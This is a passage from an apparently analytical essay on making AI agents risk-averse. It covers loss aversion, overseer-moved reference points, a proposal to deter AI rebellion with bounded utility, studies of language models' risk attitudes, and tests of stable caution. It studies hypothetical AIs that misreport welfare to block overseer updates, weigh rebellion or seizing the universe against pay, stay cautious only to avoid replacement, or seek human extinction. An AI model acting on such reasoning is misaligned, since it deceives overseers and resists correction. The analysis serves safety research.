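Exploiters push in a different direction, because they can profit from value curves that flatten, expectations they can manipulate and an agent's willingness to give in to threats. Traders can't money-pump a short-sighted agent with straight-line values, so they put little pressure on its loss weight.

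Competitors can put pressure on the loss weight without trading with the agent. A risk-neutral rival that takes 100 running gambles gains 5,000 units on average, while an agent that refuses them gains nothing. Customers who compare results will probably choose the rival. But competition doesn't always reward risk neutrality. An agent that repeatedly stakes everything on a 51 percent chance of doubling its wealth raises its expected wealth with each bet, but has only about a 0.12 percent chance of avoiding bankruptcy over ten bets. Its wealth would grow fastest in the long run if it staked about 2 percent each time. Competition over many rounds therefore favours agents that take small independent risks and avoid ruin, though over a few rounds it may favour reckless ones. Among 1,000 agents that staked everything ten times, about one would survive with 1,024 times its original wealth, and people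 might well copy it.

Training puts the most direct pressure on the loss weight, because it can change an AI that never reflects and that nobody exploits. Reinforcement learning generally favours behaviour with a higher average reward. If the reward is the plain change in welfare, accepting the running gamble earns 50 on average and refusing earns nothing, so training teaches the AI to accept. If the developer multiplies losses by 2.5 before averaging, accepting earns −25 on average, so training teaches the AI to refuse. Repeating the gamble in thousands of separate training episodes doesn't change this, because the process weights each loss before it takes the average.

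The length of an episode matters, though. If one episode contains 100 gambles and the developer scores only the total, accepting them all earns about 4,999.8 even with the loss weight. The AI then learns to behave almost exactly like an expected-value maximizer, although its reward is formally loss-averse. Scoring each gamble separately would avoid this but would also penalize harmless fluctuations.

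Training can miss rare disasters under either scoring rule. If a policy causes a catastrophe once in 10,000 episodes, 1,000 training episodes have about a 90 percent chance of including none. The loss weight then never applies, and training rewards the policy as if it were safe.

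## Choosing a form of caution that the agent has no reason to remove

If the reference point is fixed, the agent's caution fades. If the reference point is the current state, the agent would freeze that point. Scoring by running total encourages the agent to interfere with harmless rises and falls. Two other designs are meant to avoid these problems. One lets only human overseers move the reference point, and the other has no reference point and curves the whole utility function instead.

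### A reference point that only people can move

The reference point could stay fixed until human overseers move it, perhaps once a year. They could raise it as welfare rises, which would keep the agent cautious, and leave it alone during ordinary fluctuations. After a disaster, they could decide how soon the agent should treat the new level as normal. A trader couldn't move the reference point by talking to the agent, though he might still fool the overseers.

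The main problem is that the agent may want to prevent the updates. Suppose the reference is zero, welfare stands at 1,000, and the overseers are about to raise the reference to 1,000. The agent will then face one running gamble. Without the update, it will accept the gamble, which it now values at 1,050. With the update, it will refuse and stay at 1,000. By its present preferences, the update makes the outcome 50 units worse, so it would give up as much as 50 units of welfare to prevent it. If it will face 100 gambles and the overseers mean to update after each one, preventing all the updates is worth about 5,000 units to it. It could do this without defying anyone, perhaps by reporting that welfare has hardly changed.

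Other ways of scoring the future give the agent other reasons to interfere. If it uses whatever reference will be in force at the time, it wants the overseers to set a low one. Convincing them that welfare is 700 when it is really 1,000 raises its score by 300 points. If it instead scores the change in welfare between updates and adds up the scores, the timing of updates matters. Suppose welfare has fallen by 100 since the last update and is about to recover. An update now gives a score of −250, and the recovery then adds 100, for a total of −150. An update after the recovery gives zero, so the agent would like the overseers to wait.

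A trader who knows when an update is due can also profit from it. Just before the update in the first example, the agent will pay up to 50 units for the running gamble. Just after it, when the reference point has moved to the new level of welfare, the agent will pay up to another 10 units to get rid of the gamble. The agent avoids this loss only if it foresees the second trade.

A designer could compensate the agent by adding to its score whatever it loses from each update, here 50 units. The agent would then have no reason to prevent updates, but also none to keep the update process working, and an error in estimating the loss would give it a reason to interfere again. Another option is to rank deference to humans above welfare, as Nayebi does. This seems more promising, but the restraint then depends on the deference. If overseers can rely on that, they could instead require the agent to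 ask before taking a large gamble.

### Curving the whole utility function

The most developed proposal of the other kind is Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill. They want AI companies to train their systems to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power, ideally with the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw).

Here w is the AI's wealth, including the present value of its future payments, and a sets how strongly it dislikes risk. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) because the agent's attitude to a given gamble is the same however rich it is. Utility rises towards 1 but never reaches it, so even an unlimited prize is worth no more than 1.

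The proposal is meant as insurance in case an AI ends up with goals its developers didn't intend. Suppose such an AI wants only paperclips and thinks it has an even chance of seizing the universe. If it is risk-neutral, nothing less than half the universe will buy its cooperation. Now suppose a is 0.01 per dollar, and the AI thinks there is a 51 percent chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars. Failed rebellions and broken promises both leave it with nothing. Rebelling is worth at most 0.5, and cooperating is worth

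0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)).

Cooperating is better once x is above 100 × ln 51, or about $393.18. The AI therefore prefers a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of the universe. In general, if p is the chance of payment and q the chance of a successful rebellion, the payment has to be more than

(1/a) × ln(p / (p − q)).

If the AI is 90 percent sure of being paid, an offer of about $81 is enough. If rebellion is at least as likely to succeed as payment is to arrive, an AI that could win a large enough prize will rebel no matter what people offer. Forethought accepts this limit and hopes that cautious AIs of moderate power will help make their more powerful successors safe.

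At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. Forethought suggests paying tens to thousands of times more, partly to allow for errors about the AI's attitude to risk and partly because the AI may deserve fair pay.

A higher coefficient isn't always safer, because it can make an AI too cautious to cooperate. With a coefficient above about 0.072, an AI would prefer a 99 percent chance of stealing $10 to cooperating for a 51 percent chance of $394. With a very low coefficient of 0.000001, it would need about $3.9 million to cooperate, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be cheap for the work of a very capable system.

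### What the stability costs

To apply this function to the running gamble, read the units as dollars. The agent refuses when

0.5 × e^(−200a) + 0.5 × e^(100a) > 1.

Current wealth cancels out because it multiplies both sides of the inequality by the same factor. The inequality holds for any coefficient a above about 0.0048, so an agent with such a coefficient refuses the gamble whether it has ten dollars or ten million. If a is 0.01, the agent considers the gamble as bad as losing about $35.50 for certain.

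Repeating the gamble doesn't make the agent more willing to accept it. For independent gambles, the average of e^(−aw) over the whole series is the product of the averages for each gamble, so if each average is above 1, the product is too. The agent with a coefficient of 0.01 therefore treats a series of 100 gambles as a certain loss of about $3,550, although the series gains $5,000 on average. About 99 percent of the average that leads it to refuse comes from series with ten wins or fewer, which happen about once in 65 quadrillion attempts.

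An agent whose caution doesn't wear away with repetition will refuse some favorable bets, but the developer can choose how large the stakes must be before it does. The agent refuses an even chance of winning twice what it might lose when the possible loss is above about 0.48/a. Above about 0.69/a, it refuses an even bet however large the prize. With a coefficient a of 0.000001, the first limit is about $481,000 and the second about $693,000. That agent accepts 100 plays of the running gamble but won't risk more than the second limit on an even chance of taking over the world.

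A cautious agent is also easier to threaten. If someone can force the running gamble on the agent with a coefficient of 0.01, it will pay about $35 to avoid it, compared with $10 for the loss-averse agent. Forethought discusses a related worry, that outsiders might hire the AI away. It answers that such an AI cares more about whether an offer is credible than about its size. If the AI thinks its developers have a 51 percent chance of paying $394 and an outsider has at most a 50 percent chance of paying anything, the outsider can't win, however much it offers.

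### Why reflection might leave it alone

Forethought admits that choosing $394 over the universe at nearly the same odds seems unwise, but finds it "hard to see what might spur reflective AIs to abandon" such preferences. An agent with this utility function maximizes expected utility, so it satisfies the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern and avoids the usual money pumps. Long-run arguments give it no reason to change. Copies of the AI also have no reason to agree to act risk-neutrally, since each copy dislikes the combined result. A real AI can only approximate the function, and its approximations may be exploitable, but changing its preferences wouldn't give it more computing power.

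The function also removes the conflict that would lead a current-state agent to freeze its reference. Suppose we measure wealth from a moving reference point r. The utility becomes

1 − e^(−a(w − r)) = 1 − e^(ar) × e^(−aw).

Moving r only multiplies the last term by a positive number, so the agent ranks all gambles the same way whether its reference point is frozen or moving. In the earlier three-gamble example, an agent with a coefficient of 0.01 would gain nothing by freezing its reference point. It would pay about $1,000 to avoid becoming risk-neutral, whereas the loss-averse agent would pay $30.

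Forethought adds that only risk-neutral agents and agents with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) make the same choices whatever independent risks they face elsewhere. This helps in training, because developers can reward the right choice without knowing how rich the AI thinks it is or what it expects to earn. It also avoids a problem with loss aversion. A loss-averse agent may accept a large gamble because it expects to win many small ones, but a CARA agent judges the large gamble as if the small ones didn't exist.

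The table compares the five designs. The first four rows assume straight-line values and a loss weight of 2.5, and the last assumes a coefficient high enough to refuse the running gamble.

| Design | Can a series of trades exploit it? | Do later choices fit the plan? | Does the restraint last as the world improves? | Does bundling weaken it? | What would the agent want to change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
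| Fixed reference | No | Yes | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Current-state reference | Only if it looks part of the way ahead | No | Yes, if welfare is otherwise steady | Yes, if it can bind itself to a plan | It would freeze the reference |
| Running-total scoring | No | Yes | Yes, if welfare is otherwise steady | Only within one period | Nothing |
| Overseer-updated reference | Around updates, if it doesn't foresee them | Only between updates | Yes, if overseers keep updating | Yes, between updates | It would prevent or influence updates |
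| Constant absolute risk aversion | No | Yes | Yes | Not if the gambles are independent | Nothing, as far as anyone has shown |

### What reflection might still find

The last cell of the table is worded cautiously because the argument shows only that known defects are absent. An AI might reflect on its choice of $394 and find it as unwise as we do, without discovering any inconsistency. To act on that judgement, it would need another value by which the choice looks bad. An agent with only the exponential function has no such value, but a trained AI probably has many partly conflicting motives, and one of them might count against the choice.

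An AI also has less reason to remove its caution if that caution is part of what it ultimately wants. Suppose an AI wants to maximize the expected number of paperclips, and each dollar always buys one. If the AI knows this and is rational, it will be neutral about risks to its money. Training it to be cautious with money must therefore change its goal, its beliefs or its rationality. Forethought conjectures that the goal would change, because false beliefs or irrational choices would hurt the AI's performance on other tasks. If so, the AI would keep its caution on reflection, as it would keep its other goals. But if training only teaches the AI a habit for questions about gambles, it has good reason to drop the habit when it notices that being cautious lowers the expected number of paperclips.

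For the same reason, Forethought recommends paying AIs with real resources instead of points that humans control. Points would be cheaper, but an AI that is cautious about points could still be willing to gamble everything for paperclips. Human control of the score, like human control of a reference point, keeps an agent cautious only if the agent doesn't separately care about outcomes in the world.

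Even if the AI's preference is sincere, its risk aversion about money may not stay at the intended level. Suppose its utility from p paperclips is 1 − e^(−0.01p), and the price of a paperclip falls from $1 to 10 cents. Its coefficient for dollars rises from 0.01 to 0.1, and it now prefers to steal the $10, though its values haven't changed. If money is useless to it below some threshold, such as the cost of a factory, it may gamble to reach the threshold. Constant risk aversion about resources therefore requires a stable relation between resources and what the AI wants, which rapid technological change could easily disrupt.

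### Caution that gets in the way

An AI that runs a company or a research programme has to take some risks. Forethought argues that the AI needs to be cautious only about its own wealth, and that pay can encourage a different attitude to risk in other things. Hedge fund traders, for example, are mostly cautious about their own money but receive bonuses for taking risks with the fund's. The AI also needn't work less hard as it gets richer, because its utility function describes its preferences between gambles, not its effort.

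Pay is less useful when nobody can yet tell good work from bad, as in much AI safety research. Forethought suggests promising a payment that arrives once people can judge the results. In the example with a 51 percent chance of payment, a five-year delay raises the necessary sum from $394 to about $633. This could work for an AI that wants the money, but it doesn't address an AI that cares about the research itself and is just as cautious about that. Such an AI might refuse an instruction that would probably produce a great deal of good research but slightly raise the chance of losing all of it.

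An agent with such a strong fear of bad outcomes might also seem likely to seize power to prevent them. Forethought considers an AI that likes blue paperclips and hates red ones, and adds a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that creates 2,000 red ones. A successful rebellion would prevent the catastrophe, so rebelling cuts the chance of it to 10 percent. If the AI cooperates, it has a 51 percent chance of being paid enough to make 394 blue paperclips, which would partly offset the catastrophe. That leaves a 9.8 percent chance of the full catastrophe and a 10.2 percent chance of the milder one, which the AI counts as only about 2 percent as bad as the difference might suggest: paying it multiplies the harm by e^(−3.94), or about 0.019. The total is

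9.8 + 10.2 × 0.019 = about 9.998,

just under the 10 for rebelling, so the AI cooperates. The margin is tiny because the example uses nearly the smallest payment that works.

Caution could also delay a rebellion until it is almost certain to succeed. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that this would remove the "warning shots" that failed attempts might provide. The reply was that an AI could sell compelling evidence of its bad intentions, which would serve as a warning without the damage. That seems right if people take the evidence as seriously as they would an attack.

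### Resources and welfare

The AI in the running example maximizes other people's welfare. Forethought warns against giving an AI with that goal constant absolute risk aversion if nothing constrains it. If resources convert steadily into welfare, an AI that is cautious about resources and values only welfare must be equally cautious about welfare. It might then refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good, to avoid a tiny chance of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse.

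The function has this effect because it is bounded above but not below. Suppose extinction would leave welfare at zero, and survival would almost certainly bring enormous welfare but carries a small chance of ending at −2,000. With a coefficient of 0.01 per unit, the good outcome has a utility of at most 1, and the bad one has a utility of about −485 million. If the chance of the bad outcome is above about 1 in 485 million, the agent prefers extinction. With a smaller coefficient, the same problem arises for larger disasters. A loss-averse agent whose utility function is two straight lines meeting at a reference point of zero would count a 1-in-485-million risk of the bad outcome as a loss of about a hundred-thousandth of a unit, and would choose survival.

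For welfare, then, the mildness of loss aversion is partly a virtue, because it won't let one remote possibility outweigh every benefit.

Paying the AI would reduce the problem, because it could spend the money on making a catastrophe less bad. Forethought calculates that if the AI is more than 50 percent sure of receiving and spending its pay in a world where catastrophe strikes, it will obey instructions that double the risk of catastrophe. At 90 percent, it will tolerate a tenfold increase. But when the initial risk is very low, an instruction might multiply it by 1,000, and the AI would have to be more than 99.9 percent sure to obey. Forethought therefore says that companies should at least constrain any concern for welfare with rules, laws and human instructions. It expects them to do so anyway, since an unconstrained welfare maximizer might ignore its work and start a charity.

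### Whose attitude to risk the agent should follow

A developer who makes an AI cautious about its own resources must still decide how it should treat risks to other people. Thoma argues in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that the answer depends on whom the AI acts for. It may act for the individuals who used to make each decision, such as drivers, or for the designers and regulators who control thousands of machines at once.

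In one of her examples, an automated rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. Compared with the safe choice, the risky one saves either two more people or one fewer, so this is the running gamble with 100 units for each life. Thoma thinks many people would save the one for certain, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. But playing safe looks unreasonable to a designer who must settle 100 independent cases with one rule, because the safe rule saves 100 people for certain, while the risky rule saves 150 on average and has almost no chance of saving fewer than 100.

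A second example is a self-driving car that has a 0.3 percent chance of killing one person if it stays in its lane and a 0.1 percent chance of killing two if it changes lanes. Some drivers would stay in lane to avoid any chance of killing two. Over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200, with less than a 1 percent chance that changing lanes kills more than 250.

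The loss-averse agent can take either view, since it refuses the gamble in our running example when offered it once but accepts a hundred of them together. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion refuses both offers if its coefficient is above 0.0048 per unit. Reflection therefore gives it no reason to drop its caution, but where lives are at stake, designers would have good reason to consider this a defect. However, their case for risk neutrality depends on the risks being independent, so caution makes sense for them too if all the rescue centres may share a mistaken estimate.

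Thoma finds serious drawbacks whether machines follow individuals or designers. Users might choose their own risk settings, which respects reasonable disagreement but almost certainly leads to more deaths overall. If designers choose instead, users must live with decisions they would not have made, and companies or governments gain control over choices that used to belong to individuals. Bargaining doesn't remove the conflict. Because the cases are independent, a common rule doesn't improve the odds in any one person's emergency, and a cautious user has no reason of her own to agree to it.

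Thoma discusses the principle that a machine should adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk when it doesn't know the user's. Some philosophers extend this principle to people who don't exist yet. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, disputes that respect for others' attitudes requires such caution when we choose for future generations. This dispute matters for a welfare-maximizing AI that acts over many years, because most of the people it affects may not have been born when its developers choose how cautious to make it.

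## Testing the caution of a trained model

The designs compared so far have value functions that a developer could write down. A language model has no such function in its code, because it learns how to choose during its training on text and the training that follows. To find out whether it is loss-averse, a developer has to estimate its loss weight from its choices, as psychologists do with people. The developer also has to check what those choices depend on, since caution that changes with the wording of a question is a poor restraint.

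### Loss weights in language models

Recent estimates mostly put the loss weight of language models near 1, where gains and losses count equally. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, had nine models choose between sure amounts and even-chance gambles, with gains and losses of £0.20 to £12. The fitted loss weights ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, and even the highest is too low for an agent with straight-line values to refuse the running gamble.

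Five of the nine models took the gamble at least 94 percent of the time when it had the higher expected value. Llama 4 Maverick's choices depended only slightly on whether the gamble was favourable. It took 32 percent of the favourable gambles and 23 percent of the unfavourable ones, so the low first figure is weak evidence of caution.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise reports a loss weight of about 1 for Qwen3 models that reason before they answer. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) finds some weights above 1 and some below. Larger models in that study fit prospect theory better overall, but their loss weights were still unstable. Some models' choices didn't fit the theory at all, so a fitted loss weight means little for them.

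Asking a model how it would feel about an outcome gives yet another result. When Marks and Vollberg asked about one outcome at a time, eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than equal losses, the opposite of loss aversion. When two of the models rated many outcomes in one prompt, their ratings became almost proportional to the amounts, and the extra weight on gains disappeared or reversed. The ratings did not reliably explain the models' choices better than the sums of money did.

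### How far context moves the answers

A tester can change the reference point through wording alone, by describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) studied 20 models and a matched group of people. Conversational models were sensitive to this change and to the order of the options, while models built for reasoning were sensitive to neither. Comparisons between pairs of open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is a key factor in this difference. If so, a developer who finds loss aversion in a conversational model can't assume that the loss aversion will survive the next round of such training.

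Text in the prompt can also change a model's caution. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B the abstract of one of three meta-analyses of human loss aversion, whose average loss weights were 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. They then offered the models coin-toss bets with a possible gain of $6 and a possible loss that varied. The models' choices were more loss-averse when the abstract reported stronger loss aversion, even though the prompts described loss aversion as a bias. The instructions told the models to use only the information provided, so some copying is unsurprising. Still, a trader who can add a document to such a model's prompt may be able to raise or lower its loss weight.

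Who benefits and how much is at stake can also affect a model's caution. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured the sure amount that a model considers as good as a gamble. In one test, the gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing with equal chances, and a risk-neutral model would score about 9.5 on the paper's scale. Claude Opus 5 scored 9.1 when choosing for itself and 8.0 when choosing for a person. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.5 in both cases.

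In another test, the average payoff rose from $10 to $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10 percent of the average payoff for certainty at the lowest stakes and 24 percent at the highest. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure rose from zero to about 8 percent. Two smaller or older open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral throughout. A test with small sums could therefore underestimate how cautious a frontier model will be with large ones.

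Our two-line agent would look risk-neutral in both tests, because none of the outcomes is below the present level. To measure a loss weight, a developer needs gambles that can end above or below the reference point.

### Do models become more consistent as they grow?

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested fifteen OpenAI models from five generations, in up to three sizes. Newer and larger models generally gave steadier answers when the format of the question changed. They also moved towards risk neutrality. On the 20-token gamble, the full-size models' score rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

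Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the two trends have one cause: newer models more often calculate each option's expected value and choose the higher one. That calculation gives the same answer regardless of the question's wording. As evidence, they found that early models were closer to neutral when they saw all the options together or explained their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier.

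The earlier conclusion that pressure towards coherence needn't remove an agent's caution is still logically correct, but these models became consistent and risk-neutral together. A model may become consistent by adopting the simplest rule available, which for a gamble with stated numbers is to maximize the expected amount.

But models were both cautious and steady in realistic scenarios where a low result triggers a definite consequence, such as the closure of a bridge. Small changes to the prompt moved their switching point by 0.06 or less on a normalized scale, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 in cautious scenarios with no stated consequence. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively conclude that a model is steady when it can settle on a single rule, whether or not that rule is to maximize expected value.

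Claude Opus 5 is a further exception. It was strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios, and its successor, Opus 5.5, was more cautious still and often refused to choose. So newer models don't always move towards neutrality. But Opus 5 was also less steady than the other frontier models. Its switching point varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, compared with less than 0.04 for the other three. (One sentence in the paper calls it more stable, but the paper's own figures show the reverse.)

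Some of this apparent caution may not be about risk. In one scenario, Opus 5 could choose between making 14 of every 100 decisions without human review and taking an even chance of making 80 or 10. It chose the 14 and explained that it did not value independence for its own sake. A model that doesn't prefer more of what a gamble offers will refuse the gamble whatever its attitude to risk.

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 models in *AI as Decision-Maker* and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty increased risk aversion. A 10 percent rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2 to 8 percent fall in its appetite for risk. The two studies may be compatible, since this kind of training could make models more cautious while better reasoning makes them more neutral. Neither result shows that larger models have coherent preferences in the stricter sense of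 the four axioms, because a model could give the same answer to every rewording of a question and still have circular preferences.

### Training on small stakes

The obvious way to make a model more cautious is to train it on gambles. But the developer can only afford to train on small ones, and caution matters most when the stakes are enormous. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the caution learned from small gambles carries over to enormous ones. They trained for the exponential utility function that Forethought recommends, with a coefficient of 0.01 per dollar, rather than for loss aversion.

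They trained Qwen3-8B on low-stakes gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it choices with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Each choice was between a "cooperate" option with a good chance of a moderate payoff and a riskier option with a smaller chance of a vast one. The untrained model cooperated about 2 percent of the time.

| Training method | What it does | Rate of cooperating at astronomical stakes |
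|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains the model to imitate worked answers | about 70% |
| Tie training | The same, but some questions have two or three equally good options | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimization | Trains the model to prefer the cautious answer in a pair | 52% |
| Activation steering | Adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity | 39% |

Another version of the abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* gives slightly lower rates of 65, 67 and 46 percent for the first three methods. It reports mixed results for steering, which worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma models and better on Llama. According to both versions, a large part of the caution carried over but was far from reliable.

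A rate of 70 percent would be poor protection if an AI faced such choices repeatedly. If the choices were independent, the model would have less than a 3 percent chance of cooperating ten times in a row. Zhang and colleagues say that the caution is not yet consistent enough to serve as a failsafe.

The model may also have learned how to answer a certain kind of question rather than how to value risks. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* tested this by changing the format. In some tests, the model had to act through a software tool, or read "likely" and "unlikely" instead of numbers. In others, it divided a budget freely instead of choosing from a menu. In the budget task, models trained by the three methods in the table other than steering often answered in their training template and put the whole budget on the gamble.

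The paper's own method starts from a written description of a risk-averse character. One copy of the model, the teacher, has this description in its prompt. A second copy, the student, is trained to match the teacher's answers to open-ended questions, without seeing the menus used in the main test. On two Qwen models, the best students chose the target option 90 and 95 percent of the time in the changed formats, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained on the menus. On two Gemma models, training on menus worked as well or better. The larger Gemma student also became too cautious. It answered without calculating, and turned down the favourable gamble in every question designed to test how precisely it had learned the target.

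Character training also made all four models agree somewhat less with evidential decision theory, under which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. The paper describes this side effect as suitable because an agent that reasons about its copies in this way may move towards risk neutrality.

A trained attitude to risk may have a fairly simple mechanism. *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness* describes training Gemma 3 12B on 288 multiple-choice questions, each with a safe and a risky option. One question offers a choice between a meme that will certainly get 100 likes and one that will get either 1,000 or none. The model's learned preference for risky or safe options seemed to come mostly from a steering vector, the same kind of fixed internal pattern that Zhang and colleagues added directly. This would explain how a little training can affect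 many kinds of choice. It also suggests that later training could reverse the effect just as easily.

### Caution that comes from danger

An agent can also act as if it were loss-averse without giving losses extra weight. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studies an agent that maximizes its expected discounted reward, where the reward at each step is the amount it gains or loses. If its total falls to zero, it fails permanently and can earn nothing more.

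In Chen's main example, the agent can take a certain gain of 1, or a gamble with a 65 percent chance of gaining 24 and a 35 percent chance of losing 30. The gamble gains 5.1 on average. The agent takes it when it has more than 30 units, but takes the certain 1 when it has 30 or less, because a loss would then ruin it.

Chen measures the agent's apparent loss aversion by how much a loss would reduce its future prospects, divided by how much a win would improve them. Far from failure, this ratio settles at

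(z^(−r) − 1) / (1 − z),

where r is the possible loss divided by the possible gain, and z is the number between 0 and 1 that solves

β × [pz + (1 − p) × z^(−r)] = 1.

Here p is the chance of winning and β is the discount factor. The main example uses β = 0.95 and gives a ratio of about 2.23, close to the human loss weight estimated in 1992. With equal gains and losses and the same chance of winning, the ratio is still 2.14, so most of the asymmetry comes from the danger of failure. For the running gamble, p and r are both 0.5, and the ratio is only about 1.15.

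The ratio stays above 1 at any distance from failure, but it doesn't make an agent cautious when failure is far away. At that distance, neither a win nor a loss changes the agent's prospects much, so the agent chooses based on the immediate reward. An observer who estimated a loss weight of 2.23 from the agent's value function and expected steady caution would be wrong.

Chen solved 495 versions of the problem. Near failure, the danger makes the agent cautious if both options improve its position on average, but makes it gamble if both worsen it. The agent gambled in the states closest to failure in all 69 versions of the second kind. In one example, it can lose 16 units for certain or take a gamble that loses 18 on average but has a 40 percent chance of gaining 30. It gambles in the 16 states nearest failure because the certain loss would make it fail. A simple learning program given no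 model of the environment learned the same patterns, so training in an environment with permanent failures could produce them in an AI.

Suppose an AI cares only about average welfare, but expects its developers to replace it if welfare falls by 100 units. If it values its future work at 150 units, losing the running gamble would leave it 250 units worse off, so it refuses, as the loss-averse agent does. If the developers withdraw the threat, or the AI finds a way to avoid replacement, it accepts. And if it expects them to replace it unless welfare rises by 100, it will accept an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 200, which loses 50 units on average, because a win would save its future work. This AI is cautious only to avoid being replaced, so a change in its circumstances can make it reckless.

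### Five tests

A single refusal does not show why a model is cautious, but a developer can learn much more from the model's answers to a set of related offers. The table shows how five designs would answer, assuming that welfare is otherwise steady and that each agent foresees its later choices. The loss weight is 2.5 where it applies, and the coefficient of constant absolute risk aversion is 0.01 per unit.

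| Offer | Fixed reference | Current-state reference | Running-total scoring | Constant absolute risk aversion | Expected-value maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running gamble at the start | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| Running gamble after a rise of 1,000 | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| At the start, an even chance of gaining 2,600 or losing 1,000 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |
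| At the start, two running gambles that settle together | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |
| At the start, a binding contract for two running gambles a period apart, for 5 units | Declines | Pays | Declines | Declines | Declines |
| Choice of successor | Stays as it is | Freezes its reference | Stays as it is | Stays as it is | Stays as it is |

The developer should first offer the same gamble from different reference points. This means changing the level of welfare, then keeping the final levels the same and describing them as gains and then as losses. If only the description changes the answer, the caution depends on wording. The developer should also repeat the gamble with and without a threat of shutdown, since caution that disappears with the threat is the kind of strategy Chen describes. An agent that has lost 1,000 units and accepts an even chance of winning them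 back or losing another 1,100 probably has a value curve that flattens as losses grow, or is trying to avoid some failure.

The second test compares single gambles with bundles. A model that refuses one gamble but accepts a hundred independent copies of it is cautious only until it can combine them. The developer should then tell the model that one coin toss will settle all hundred. A loss-averse agent would refuse this package, so a model that still accepts either isn't effectively loss-averse or doesn't understand how the risks are connected. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used similar variations when they tested 28 models on the St. Petersburg game, changing how often the model could play and how much money it started with. They warn that cautious-looking answers don't necessarily come from the same mechanisms as human caution.

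In the third test, the model can pay to commit itself to taking two gambles. Paying suggests that it expects its later self to refuse a gamble that it now wants to take. After the first gamble settles, the developer offers to cancel the second for a fee. A model that pays both to commit and to cancel has preferences that a trader could exploit.

In the fourth test, the model chooses which of several policies will make its later decisions. The developer should describe what each policy does, without labels such as "rational" or "risk-averse", and then put the chosen policy in charge. A model that picks a policy with a frozen reference point is choosing to keep its loss aversion but drop the rule that moves the reference point. A model that hands over to an expected-value maximizer just before a single large gamble probably never valued its caution.

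The fifth test repeats the other four after the model has reasoned at length, including about the best arguments for risk neutrality. If the refusals disappear, the caution was probably a habit that the model drops once it does the calculation. If they remain, the developer has some evidence that the caution is stable, but only against the arguments the model has considered.

In every test, a model's choices are better evidence of caution than its statements. A model that says it endorses caution may only be repeating its training or its prompt. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate reward model, which scores answers rather than making choices, and it ranked cautious reasoning above the alternatives 99.6 percent of the time. Yet the best models that made their own choices cooperated only about 70 percent of the time. Choices between lotteries are also limited evidence. Mikaelson and colleagues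 note that they may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own. The developer should therefore include many tasks in which the model spends real resources. A model that takes the dangerous option once in a hundred choices still has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 independent trials without taking it.
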